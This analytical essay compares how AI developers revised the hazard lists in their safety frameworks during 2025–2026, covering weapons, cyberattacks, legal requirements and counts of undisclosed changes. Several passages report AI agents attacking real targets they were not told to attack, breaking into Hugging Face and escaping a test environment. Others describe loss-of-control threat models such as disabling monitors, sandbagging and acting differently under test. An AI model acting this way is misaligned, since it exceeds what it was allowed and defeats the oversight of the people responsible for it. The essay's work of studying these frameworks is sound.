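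These percentages correspond to only four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so the evidence is weak. If AI made no difference, each of the nine people who finished was about equally likely to come from either group, and the probability that exactly four came from the AI group is about 25%. If AI doubled a novice's chance of finishing, about two in three finishers should come from the AI group, and the probability of exactly four is about 10%. Someone who initially considered these two possibilities equally likely should now put the probability of a doubling at 29%. The trial is some evidence against a large effect, but it can't rule one out.

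The trial does show that a model can score well on written biology questions without making a novice competent in a laboratory, since about 94% of the participants failed to finish. That would justify changing the tests or giving quick written tests less weight, but not removing safeguards from models released in 2026, which the novices never used. The trial also provides no evidence about experts, who already have the laboratory skills that novices lack. Anthropic called the results ambiguous and kept its safeguards for known weapons as a precaution, which seems right on this evidence.

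The evidence on novel weapons is mostly expert judgement. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced attackers produce them. It rated the risk "low" with substantial uncertainty, which was higher than its rating for any of the other three hazards in the report. Anthropic also judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, fell below the threshold.

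*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment from September 2026, agrees with that conclusion but criticises how Anthropic reached it. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the tests with human specialists, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers estimated that the human participants in one automated test had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, so the test may have understated what the model could do. They were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of its chemical and biological findings before release.

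### Did the companies have good reasons?

OpenAI's reason for moving nuclear weapons is the best published for any of the removals discussed so far. It concerns the hazard, includes what prevents an attacker from succeeding, and would not apply equally to everything else on the list. But it is little evidence of whether a model has the dangerous ability. If only people with security clearances can measure that ability, they should do so. OpenAI promised to consult US national security officials on how to measure it.

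Anthropic fails the reason test in both places where it explained version 3.0, the changelog and the announcement. The February Risk Report is the natural place to look for a fuller explanation, because Anthropic's policy requires each Risk Report to set out the criteria for choosing threat models, and this one has an appendix on them. But someone who read only the framework would not learn that Anthropic had dropped two kinds of weapon. OpenAI, by contrast, listed its own move in its change log and explained it beside the new categories.

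Anthropic may have been updating its text to match its practice. In a post on biological risk, it wrote that biological weapons had been a major initial focus of its tests and safeguards because of the potential consequences. When it introduced stronger protections in May 2025, it described them as covering all four kinds of weapon. By February 2026 it was describing the same standard as primarily about chemical and biological weapons. This change could be learning, but Snook's practical drift would look the same from outside. The potential consequences are a good reason to put biology first, but not to leave out nuclear weapons.

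Anthropic could also have been following its competitors, since Meta and OpenAI already had the same two kinds of weapon on their main lists. It is less likely to have made the change for convenience, because it kept both the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and the burdensome safeguards it had been applying against them for nine months. A company trying to reduce its burden would have weakened those first. OpenAI wasn't obviously avoiding a threshold in 2025 either, because it said that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology.

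The timing of Anthropic's May 2026 revision is more suspicious, because the company rewrote the threshold for novel weapons two days before it released the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. It could address this suspicion by also assessing its newer models against the February wording and publishing both results.

Chemical weapons are the main problem for consistency. OpenAI considers them potentially less severe than biological weapons, much as it considers radiological weapons less severe than nuclear ones, yet it kept chemical weapons on its main list. It may think that models can help more with chemistry, but it didn't explain why it treated chemical and radiological weapons differently. It also prioritizes biological tests and uses their results as indicators for the whole category, so it might miss a model that was unusually good at chemistry. If a later edition drops chemical weapons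 because few people were testing for them, that would be drift, even if the edit looked like a routine cleanup.

Events so far support keeping biological weapons on the list. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reports that Anthropic described several cases in which scientific researchers used its models to work on such weapons. These cases show that people try to use models this way, but not how much the models helped. They also don't show whether the decision about nuclear weapons was right.

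OpenAI has a process that could restore nuclear weapons to their earlier place in its framework. The company promised to review each Research Category periodically and send the results to its Safety Advisory Group, which can recommend changes to the framework. It still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about building nuclear weapons and tests whether they do. Its companion document has risk tiers for all four kinds of weapon, so the company evidently thinks it can draw some line on help with nuclear weapons.

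Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, which gives it a regular chance to reconsider its exclusion of nuclear and radiological weapons. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August report still covered only biological and chemical weapons. In its framework, Anthropic does not specify any finding that would lead it to include the other two again.

OpenAI hasn't named such a finding either, but its argument implies one. It moved nuclear weapons partly because the essential knowledge is classified, so it should move them back if a government laboratory finds that a model can work out that knowledge on its own. The public might never hear of such a result. OpenAI plans to respond by strengthening safeguards in consultation with the US government, but it hasn't promised to announce that it has done so.

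## Cyberattacks: different treatment at OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic's framework has never had a separate threshold for cyberattacks, though it had one for nuclear weapons until the company dropped it. Anthropic can't have copied this omission from its competitors, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all list cyberattacks, which are also one of the Frontier Model Forum's three areas of near-agreement.

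### Two classifications

OpenAI has tracked cyberattack risk since its first framework in December 2023. Under the 2025 edition, a model reaches the High threshold if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

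In version 2.0 of its framework, from October 2024, Anthropic put cyber operations on a separate list of abilities with no threshold. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post about that version on the forum LessWrong, covers the entry in one sentence, saying that these abilities "require significant investigation".

Cyber operations were still the only entry on the list in version 2.2. Anthropic defined the ability as significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks. It promised to consult experts on how models might help both attackers and defenders, and to test models before or after release. It would consider tiered access or phased release for models with advanced cyber abilities, and hoped to publish updates about every six months. Anthropic aimed to use this work to set the threshold and safeguards in a later version of the framework.

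Version 3.0 (February 2026) had neither a cyber threshold nor the list. Zhu found that Anthropic did not mention the list's removal in its published account of the revision, but warns that such an omission is not evidence of motive.

Anthropic has not added a cyber threshold since. Its summaries of versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 describe changes to other thresholds, to its freedom to pause and to the powers of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still the current version in mid-November, has the same four headings as version 3.0, none of them for cyberattacks. It rewords the sabotage heading to refer to misaligned models in high-stakes settings.

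| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Status of cyberattack | Tracked since December 2023 | Under investigation from October 2024; not listed since February 2026 |
| What the framework requires | Safeguards before release at High; a halt to development at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Nothing specific to cyberattack |
| What the company did in 2026 | Treated a model as High in February and another as Critical in September | Kept a model off general release because of its cyber ability |

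### Anthropic's reasons, and whether they fit the rest of its list

In version 2.2, Anthropic gave two reasons for not setting a cyber threshold. It did not yet know where the threshold should be or which safeguards to require, and it thought stronger safeguards might be unnecessary because defenders could use the same abilities.

The point about defenders distinguishes cyberattack from chemical and biological weapons, but not from automated research. A model that finds a flaw in a program can help the program's owner fix it, whereas Anthropic saw no clear reason to expect a matching improvement in defences against chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report said that automated research could also bring "enormous benefits", but the company kept a threshold for it. A hazard can have a good use and still need safeguards. For example, defenders may need months to install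 a repair that attackers can study on the day it comes out.

Uncertainty about where to put the threshold was a better reason in 2024 than in 2026. Version 2.2 tied each threshold to specific safeguards, so a badly placed threshold could have imposed heavy requirements for little benefit. In version 3.0, Anthropic largely gave up specifying tests and controls in advance and instead asked for a strong argument that the risk is low. It used this approach for sabotage, which is at least as hard to measure as the risk from cyberattacks. It could also have asked for an argument that small groups would not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by hacking.

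In 2026 Anthropic gave a more general reason for its short list. It wants the framework to focus on its highest-priority catastrophic risks, and it leaves other concerns to its Usage Policy, the rules customers must follow. It uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe potential harms from AI, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The EU's code of practice covers cyber offence, but Anthropic says it will use separate documents to handle legal requirements that go beyond the framework.

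Mowshowitz calls it "odd" that Anthropic leaves cyber risks out of its core threat models. He says he understands the argument that these risks are not catastrophic enough by themselves, but thinks the company has to deal with them in practice.

That argument is plausible, because most cyberattacks do damage that people can repair, but it is difficult to apply to the rest of Anthropic's list. The threshold for known weapons includes chemical weapons made by people with basic technical training. An attack with one could kill a great many people, but it would be unlikely to threaten humanity's existence or destabilise global systems. A cyberattack that shut down payment systems or electricity in several countries for weeks seems closer to that definition. Anthropic could answer that a cyberattack on that scale is much less likely than a chemical attack, or that a model would add less to it.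 Anthropic would need to give some evidence about probability or uplift to support either answer.

Anthropic also seems to treat cyber ability as a serious danger elsewhere in its work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is, describes how the company measures its defences against distillation, the training of a rival model on an existing model's answers. Anthropic counts an attempt as successful if it collects enough transcripts and the copy improves on tests the company considers high-risk, which cover coding, cyber offence and biology. So Anthropic groups cyber offence with biology when deciding which abilities to protect from copying, although it treats the two differently when deciding which abilities need a threshold.

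### What models could do by 2026

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a computer network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 60%.

A 30% success rate can understate the risk, because an attacker can easily try again. If attempts were independent, five of them would give an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83). Real attempts on one target are not independent, because a defence that stops the first may stop the rest, and a failed attempt can alert the defenders. The 30% result still shows that a model could join many separate steps into a complete attack, which is the ability OpenAI's thresholds are about.

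In late July, the Institute ran another test on models that had live internet access and lacked their normal safeguards. According to ai.rud.is, the Institute ran one challenge 122 times, and in ten of those runs a model acted against real targets that nobody had told it to attack. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The two models can't be ranked by these totals without knowing how many runs each had. The totals are also evidence of both what the models tend to do and how skilled they are.

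Evidence about human attackers comes mostly from Anthropic. The company analysed 832 accounts it had banned, which were linked to malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) adds cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic thinks AI increases the risk more by helping attackers throughout an attack than by developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program), which many commentators worry about most. In its view, AI lets attackers work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources.

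If that is right, it affects where a cyber threshold should be set. In version 2.2, Anthropic gave examples of rare skills, such as finding chains of unknown flaws and writing complex malware. A threshold based on those skills could miss a model that makes thousands of ordinary criminals twice as fast. OpenAI's High threshold partly covers this danger, because its criteria include whether a model lets attackers work at a larger scale.

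The cases also involve Anthropic's widely sold Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the Mythos models. Restricting its most capable model, as Anthropic did, therefore does not address much of the misuse it has observed.

### Holding back a model without a threshold

Anthropic limited who could use its Mythos models because of their cyber ability. According to the most detailed account, from ai.rud.is, tests before release showed a large advance in Mythos 5's offensive cyber ability. Anthropic published the evidence and started Project Glasswing, a joint effort to secure critical software. It kept the model off general release until it had safeguards for a public version, Fable 5, which is the same trained model with filters that block more requests. Mythos 5 itself is still available only by invitation, through Project Glasswing.

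No threshold in Anthropic's framework required any of this. Version 3.1, published on 2 April, had made it clearer that Anthropic could pause development whenever it thought appropriate. Version 3.4 adds that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing development or release even in cases the framework doesn't cover.

A company's list of hazards does not fully determine which ones it acts on or controls. Anthropic looked for the ability to carry out cyberattacks, found it, published its findings and delayed the release of a valuable product. It also bans attackers and, according to ai.rud.is, is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days so it can spot attacks spread over many innocent-looking requests. These steps show that it had not forgotten about cyberattacks. OpenAI had a cyber threshold, but its agents still broke into Hugging Face.

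But a threshold would have settled several questions that Anthropic instead left to its own judgement. For known chemical and biological weapons, its framework requires that a developer should be able to show that its models will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The framework has no such standard for cyberattacks, so when Anthropic decided that Fable 5's filters were good enough for general release, outsiders could not compare that decision with anything the company had said in advance.

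The framework also leaves cyberattack out of several promises that could have constrained Anthropic's judgement:

- In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards, at similar cost, but only for its "prioritized risks". If OpenAI developed much better protection against cyber misuse, this promise would not apply.
- Anthropic's promise to delay development when it is clearly ahead of competitors depends on the threshold for automated research. A model could be extremely dangerous as a hacker and not trigger it.
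- In version 3.4, Anthropic promises a separate analysis of an internal model if the model poses much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier ones. Greater cyber ability alone would not be enough, even though a model held back because of that ability is likely to be in internal use.

The Risk Reports have the same gap. ai.rud.is found neither a chapter on offensive cyber ability nor a rating for it in the August report, though its author considers cyber the biggest reason for the changes in the document. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", mainly because of the Institute's July test, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". This was a cautious response to the danger of a model attacking by itself. But the report doesn't rate how much the same model would help a human criminal, so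 the external reviewers who comment on the Risk Reports have no cyber rating to challenge.

A fixed threshold can be wrong, as Anthropic's difficulties with automated research show, and a company can use discretion well. Discretion may even have let Anthropic act earlier than a threshold set in 2024 would have. But one good decision is weak evidence about the next. Anthropic held back a model when doing so also brought it favourable attention and useful partners. It might decide differently if delaying a model would lose it customers, and it could point to competition as a respectable reason. According to ai.rud.is, GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, is about as capable as Mythos 5. If so, limiting Mythos 5 to invited users prevents less harm than it appears to, and Anthropic could cite that to release the next model without breaking any written commitment.

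The lack of a threshold therefore seems to have done little harm in 2026, but it left outsiders unable to predict or check what Anthropic would do. Enabling them to do so is a large part of the purpose of publishing a framework.

### An omission as a decision

Anthropic has issued eight versions of its framework since October 2024, from 2.0 to 3.4, and none has a cyber threshold. Leaving a hazard off the list is also a decision, and a developer makes it again with each new version, whether or not anyone discusses it.

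The renewals in versions 3.3 and 3.4 mean more than the one in version 3.2. Version 3.2, on 29 April, was about the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and a company need not reconsider every hazard to change who approves an external reviewer. Anthropic issued versions 3.3 and 3.4 after the Institute's April result, and in each it rewrote a threshold to "better track the threat model of concern", so it was already asking whether its list of thresholds fitted the dangers. In version 2.1, Anthropic had also promised to review the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It upgraded them in May 2025, and in the next version, nine months later, it removed cyberattack from the list of abilities under investigation.

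Omissions are unusually hard to notice because a redline can't show that something is still missing. Version 3.0 had no redline, and someone who read every marked-up copy published since then would have found nothing about cyberattack. People inside a company who compare each version only with the previous one come to treat whatever was already missing as normal, as happened with the O-rings.

A developer can't explain every hazard it leaves out, because the possible hazards are endless. It is reasonable to expect an explanation when the developer once named the hazard, when its main competitors track it, or when the developer already uses costly safeguards against it. Cyberattacks meet all three conditions at Anthropic.

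Outsiders can test the consistency of leaving a hazard out much as they would test a removal, by taking the best reason for the omission and checking whether it also counts against hazards the developer kept. Anthropic does poorly on this test, because each of its reasons for leaving out cyberattack does. Automated research has benefits just as cyber ability has defensive value, thresholds are also hard to set for sabotage, and the harm from chemical weapons is also limited in scale. The three reasons together might single out cyberattack, but Anthropic has not made that argument in its framework.

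To judge a company's foresight, we must treat its omission of a hazard as a prediction that it will not need exceptional precautions against that hazard before the next revision. Anthropic's prediction about cyberattacks soon proved wrong. In the month Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its framework, OpenAI treated a model as High for cyberattack, and by the summer Anthropic was restricting one of its own models for the same reason.

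Version 2.2 looks much better by this test. It named the hazard and mentioned tiered access and phased release as possible responses, and Anthropic later used roughly these measures with Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company had deleted the passage shortly before it needed them.

Anthropic more likely deleted the list while tidying up during a complete rewrite than to escape a burden, since the list had committed it only to investigate and report its findings. That would be a case of drift, because nobody asked what would happen to the single entry when the list didn't fit the new structure of four priorities. Anthropic may instead have investigated cyberattacks and concluded that they did not need a threshold. In that case the investigation had served its purpose, but the company should have published the result, as it had said it hoped to do about every six months.

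## Hazard lists set by law: Meta, xAI and the compliance documents

Cyberattack is missing from Anthropic's main framework, but a developer that follows the European Union's code of practice for AI has to assess it. The EU and California have both named severe hazards that the largest developers must consider, and developers have begun to rewrite their lists to match.

### The hazards each law names

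The EU's list is part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones on the European market. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers of these models must always assess four hazards: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

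Developers also have to look for other hazards. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), they compile their own lists from broad types of risk, including risks to public health, fundamental rights and society's well-being, and then write scenarios for how each could play out.

California's list is in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. In the framework it issued two days earlier, xAI (2025) quotes the law's definition of catastrophic risk. Under that definition, a model has to contribute materially, in one of three ways, to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The table lists the three ways beside the EU's four hazards. New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

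| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | All four kinds | Expert-level help in creating or releasing any of the four kinds |
| Cyberattack | Cyber offence in general | Only attacks a model carries out without meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | Yes | A model evades its developer's or user's control, or does without oversight what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it |
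| Manipulation | Yes | Not named, though theft includes fraud |
| Other hazards | Developers must look for them | None in the definition |

California's clause on cyberattack covers only attacks that no human is directing, so it excludes a criminal's use of a model to break into a hospital. Anthropic's reports on misuse mostly describe cases like this, in which human attackers work faster with a model's help. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fits the clause's description, but it did far less damage than the law's definition requires.

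The law's threshold for harm is also much lower than OpenAI's. A fraud that took $1,000 from each of just over a million victims would meet it, but only if a model ran the fraud by itself and a court treated it as a single incident.

### Where the lists came from

The people who led the drafting of the EU chapter describe themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking, in a statement in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *AI Act Documents*. The European Commission had appointed them nine months earlier. They revised each draft after consulting interested parties. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, for example, followed a review of comments on the second. The AI Act's introductory text had already mentioned weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves.

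The drafters had settled on the four hazards by that third draft, in March 2025. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework the following month, so it was not copying the EU at that point.

The hazards listed in California's SB 53 are similar to those in SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, which the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 covered mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and serious crimes that a model commits with little human oversight.

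Both sets of lawmakers drew on developers' existing frameworks, so developers helped to write the hazard lists they now have to follow. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who graded twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that legislation uses these documents as a source.

### What a developer owes when it revises

Developers that sign the Code promise to create a framework, put it into practice and keep it up to date. According to Zhu, signatories must assess their framework at least every twelve months. Each update needs a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed, and the developer has five business days to send it to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees the rules. California law requires a large developer that makes a "material modification" to publish the new framework with a justification within thirty days,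 but it does not define "material".

Both sets of rules thus require something close to the reason test, since a developer has to explain why it made a change. But the explanation can be so general that it could apply to almost any revision. When Anthropic revised its companion document in March 2026, it justified new risk tiers for every hazard by saying they would "better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments".

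A legal minimum can also lead a company to relax a stricter practice of its own. Microsoft used to discuss how to improve its framework every six months. Zhu found that in February 2026 Microsoft changed this to at least every twelve months, and described the change as aligning with "regulatory obligations". The EU's rule permits more frequent reviews, so Microsoft could have kept its old schedule.

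### Meta's additions

Meta's February 2025 framework listed only cyberattack and chemical and biological weapons, and Meta presented it as following from the voluntary commitments it had signed in May 2024. The *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced it in April 2026, adds loss of control as a full risk category. It also names two "emerging" hazards (nuclear and radiological weapons, and physical autonomy), which Meta will study but does not yet apply thresholds to. Physical autonomy covers cases such as a model that directs a swarm of drones or runs a power grid, and none of the other four developers has a heading for it.

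For loss of control, Meta doesn't try to list the catastrophes that might follow. It asks how people could lose either of two means of control:

- **Evaluating a model before release.** AI research might speed up until new abilities appear faster than testers can assess them, or a model might behave differently in tests than in use.
- **Monitoring a model in operation.** The model might disable the monitoring system, or learn to act so that the system notices nothing.

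This brings automated research, sandbagging and much of what OpenAI calls undermining safeguards under one heading, with tests for each. One early checkpoint is whether a model can reliably complete software tasks that take a professional two hours or more. Another is whether it can pursue a side task that conflicts with its main task without doing much worse on the main one. Passing any checkpoint leads to harder and more realistic tests. Meta calls its threat modelling "nascent", much as OpenAI did, but it still set thresholds.

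One of Meta's harder tests is whether AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which is Google DeepMind's wording from the previous September. Unlike Google, Meta explains how it would check. Models would have to repeatedly reach the top scores on new benchmarks within six months of publication, over about eighteen months and in several areas such as mathematics and scientific knowledge. The measure is crude because it depends on how hard people make the benchmarks. But Meta seems to have improved the vague phrase it copied by adding a test that an outsider could apply.

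Meta also lowered its threshold for danger. Its main standard had been whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning the model was essential to it. Now a model only has to "substantially contribute" to one. The baseline for comparison is less clear, because Meta considers what people could do without general-purpose AI when deciding whether to list a hazard, but its comparison group may use existing AI models when it measures uplift. If a competitor released a dangerous model, the hazard would therefore stay on the list, but Meta's own model could look less dangerous.

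Meta promises to justify changes to its framework in the change log at the back. The log lists the three new hazards but gives no reason for any of them. In its announcement, Meta connects the update to models becoming more advanced, which is a general reason about the hazard. In the body of the framework, Meta explains that it chose its two means of control because it could identify and measure how they might fail, and that it held back on nuclear weapons because materials are harder to get than expertise. As with OpenAI, that argument is much weaker for radiological weapons.

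Loss of control also fits Meta's own criteria badly. The criteria are roughly OpenAI's without the one on measurability, and they require a catastrophic outcome. Losing the ability to monitor a model is not itself a catastrophe, but Meta says in a footnote that it assumes one would eventually follow. That assumption is sensible, but a similar one could justify including manipulation, which Meta leaves out except for large-scale scams, which it lists under cyberattack.

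California's SB 53 may be the best explanation for this pattern. Its definition covers the three areas Meta added: nuclear and radiological weapons, models that evade control, and models that injure people without supervision. Meta uses the law's wording to describe physical autonomy, as operating with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The law doesn't name manipulation. The EU's Code requires developers to assess it, but Meta declined to sign the Code in July 2025.

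If Meta did work from the statute, it added a lot to it, because the law contains no tests for loss of control. But Meta's foresight was mixed. It left "loss of ability to contain AI" among the topics for further research, with escape from the company's computers and autonomous replication as examples, and three months later OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment.

### xAI's four headings

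xAI's list stayed the same for most of 2025. Its two drafts from February covered malicious use and loss of control, and so did the framework that xAI (2025) issued in August. In December it kept both headings, renamed the document and added that it complied with California's law. Then in June 2026 it replaced them with the EU's four hazards. Zhu found no changelog, announcement or other account of any of these revisions.

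xAI (2026) attributes the new list to its own work: "Early analysis has established four primary risk domains". A footnote to that sentence credits the EU's Code. The wording also resembles a ready-made framework from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR based the first edition mainly on the Code's third draft and gave up its copyright so that anyone could use the text. The August edition, by METR (2025), refers to "the four primary risk categories". xAI could have analysed the hazards and reached the same four, but it gives no sign of what the analysis consisted of.

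Manipulation is the clearest case of copying. xAI gives each of the other three hazards a subsection describing its tests and safeguards. It lists manipulation and describes it in one sentence of the introduction, but gives it no threat model, test or safeguard of its own. xAI has described less work on manipulation than OpenAI has, even though OpenAI's main framework leaves the hazard out, so comparing only the headings would be misleading.

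xAI's change to its cyberattack entry looks more like learning. In December xAI reported that outside assessors had found its models less skilled at hacking than a human professional, so it relied on its basic policy of refusing criminal requests. By June it had concluded that frontier models could give attackers "meaningful uplift", and it described cyber tests, moderation filters and monitoring. The change fits what the UK AI Security Institute had found in the meantime, although xAI did not cite the institute or say that its own assessment had changed.

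xAI also removed its numerical criteria. In December it would release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and if its dishonesty rate was below 1 in 2 on a test called MASK. This test compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. xAI used the result as its criterion for loss of control. In June it wrote instead that it applies "a systemic risk acceptance criteria to each identified risk", with a margin of safety, and considers the scale and probability of harm. It refers to risk tiers but does not define any.

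There was a good case for replacing the old honesty criterion. A model that lied in 49% of MASK's test cases would have passed, and nobody has shown that a particular score on the test means people can keep a model under control. A broad judgement that uses many kinds of evidence can be better than one bad number. But an outsider could have run the test and found that xAI had broken the old rule. The new rule prohibits almost nothing, because xAI alone decides what is acceptable. The company said in December that it planned to add more numerical thresholds, but six months later its framework had no numerical thresholds at all.

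xAI therefore fails the reason and traceability tests. The June revision came after California's duty to justify changes had taken effect, and dropping two numerical limits certainly looks material. xAI may have explained itself privately to regulators. If so, the public learned nothing from it, and the EU's duty to send changelogs to the AI Office would not by itself change that.

### Two lists in one company

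Anthropic and OpenAI met the new rules by writing separate documents. Anthropic issued its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before California's SB 53 took effect. The framework's changelog, which Zhu reproduces, refers to four "systemic risk categories". In March 2026 Anthropic added what it called nascent tiers for harmful manipulation. Neither manipulation nor cyberattack is a heading in its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the compliance framework, Anthropic also promises a changelog with justifications within thirty days of a material update, which closely follows the wording of SB 53.

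OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework followed in May 2026. It includes a section on how OpenAI updates, approves and assesses the document, as well as the risk tiers. The table compares OpenAI's two lists.

| Hazard | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Tracked | Risk tiers |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Risk tiers |
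| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research | Risk tiers, in one group with the other weapons |
| Manipulation | Removed | Risk tiers |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked | Part of loss of control |
| Long-range autonomy; undermining safeguards | Research | Mostly within loss of control, with exploratory tiers |

The companion document reverses the main exclusions of 2025, at least on paper. OpenAI wrote the new tiers without withdrawing its earlier arguments for taking persuasion and nuclear weapons off its main list. The two lists can be reconciled if the Preparedness Framework contains the hazards OpenAI considers most serious and the companion document contains the hazards regulators expect it to assess. But then a reader needs to know which safeguards depend on which list.

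A company with two lists also has to keep them consistent. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in its main framework on 26 May 2026 and made a corresponding change in the companion document on 8 June, so the two documents had different thresholds for thirteen days. A delay this short probably does no harm, but the risk grows if different teams maintain the documents and one never hears about a change the other made, which is much like how Snook's practical drift began.

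### The case for legal lists, and against them

The law has corrected some long-standing omissions by developers. By mid-2026, OpenAI again had tiers for manipulation, Anthropic had a document that covers more hazards than its main list, and Meta had added loss of control. Shared headings also make it easier for outsiders to compare developers. The drafters in Brussels showed foresight by making loss of control a required hazard more than a year before the attack on Hugging Face, at about the time OpenAI was moving most of its own version to the Research Categories.

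Legal deadlines also explain the timing of some revisions. Anthropic and xAI both published in the last two weeks of December 2025 because a law was about to take effect, so the dates give little reason to think that either company was avoiding a threshold. They are also no evidence that either had learned anything about the hazards.

Compliance does worse when judged by developers' reasons for listing a hazard. A developer that lists manipulation because the Code requires it would have the same reason to list it however large or small the hazard was. The question is then why the lawmakers included it. They should have had a reason based on the hazard itself, but their sources included developers' frameworks.

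Agreement between lists is weaker evidence that a hazard is serious when some lists copy others. Suppose a careful analyst would list a hazard 80% of the time if it is serious and 40% of the time if it isn't. Starting from even odds, if four analysts list it independently, the probability that it is serious rises to 94%. If three of them copied the fourth, their agreement counts as only one analyst's judgment, and the probability is 67%. The agreement on manipulation between the Code, METR's template and xAI's June list is much closer to the second case. Agreement on biological weapons is better evidence, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had listed them before either law existed and had described how a model might help.

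A small developer with few specialists may do better to copy a hazard list that experts have debated for months than to invent its own. It should then develop a threat model and a test for each hazard on the list. Meta did this for loss of control, but xAI did not do it for manipulation.

The risk of a hazard list becoming fixed is greater in California, where a statute defines the three routes to catastrophe and only the legislature can amend them. The law's definition doesn't stop companies from listing more, and Meta's and OpenAI's frameworks both do. The EU's rule is more flexible because it requires developers to search for other hazards too, but that search has produced few visible results so far. xAI names four hazards, OpenAI's companion document has tiers for four, and Anthropic's changelog refers to four categories.

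Neither law gives automated AI research its own heading. Anthropic and OpenAI placed it under loss of control in their companion documents, and Meta did the same in its framework, so all three still have thresholds for it. xAI had no threshold for it, but said in December 2025 that it might publish how much of its code its own models write. xAI dropped that item when it adopted the EU's four headings in June.

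## What counts of changes show about direction and disclosure

The revisions discussed so far stand out because they affected a major hazard or because a critic noticed them, so they may not be typical of how developers revise their frameworks. Finding out what is typical requires counting the unremarkable changes too, as Zhu did in September 2026.

### How Zhu counted the changes

Zhu collected the public versions of all twelve developers' frameworks. Seven developers had published more than one version, for a total of nineteen revisions. Zhu traced twelve of those revisions in full.

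The unit of the count is a commitment, which is any statement that commits a developer to a practice, whether worded as strongly as "must" or as weakly as "may". For each revision, Zhu looked for every old commitment in the new version, then for commitments with no predecessor. The resulting list has 710 entries.

A change is material if it alters a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how binding it is, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a test result. Zhu recorded whether the developer had strengthened, weakened or removed each old commitment, or moved it to a companion document or a non-binding section. If a change made a commitment stronger in one way and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as a weakening.

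Zhu then compared each material change with the developer's revision account. A change is "announced" if someone who read only the account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. It is "partially announced" if the account identifies the commitment, or a specific group of commitments, but not the direction or substance of the change. Otherwise it is "silent". With M material changes, of which P are partially announced and S are silent, the silent revision rate has two forms:

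strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

OpenAI made 42 material changes to its safety framework in April 2025. It fully announced 18, partially announced 14 and did not announce 10. The strict rate of nondisclosure, which includes the partially announced changes, is therefore 24/42, or 57%, and the lenient rate, which excludes them, is 10/42, or 24%. One unannounced change weakened a 2023 promise to continue giving researchers and governments access to OpenAI's models for outside testing. The new edition had only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the twelve items in the change log mentioned the difference.

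### How much developers disclosed, and which way they moved

The table gives Zhu's counts. Naver is a South Korean internet company.

| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
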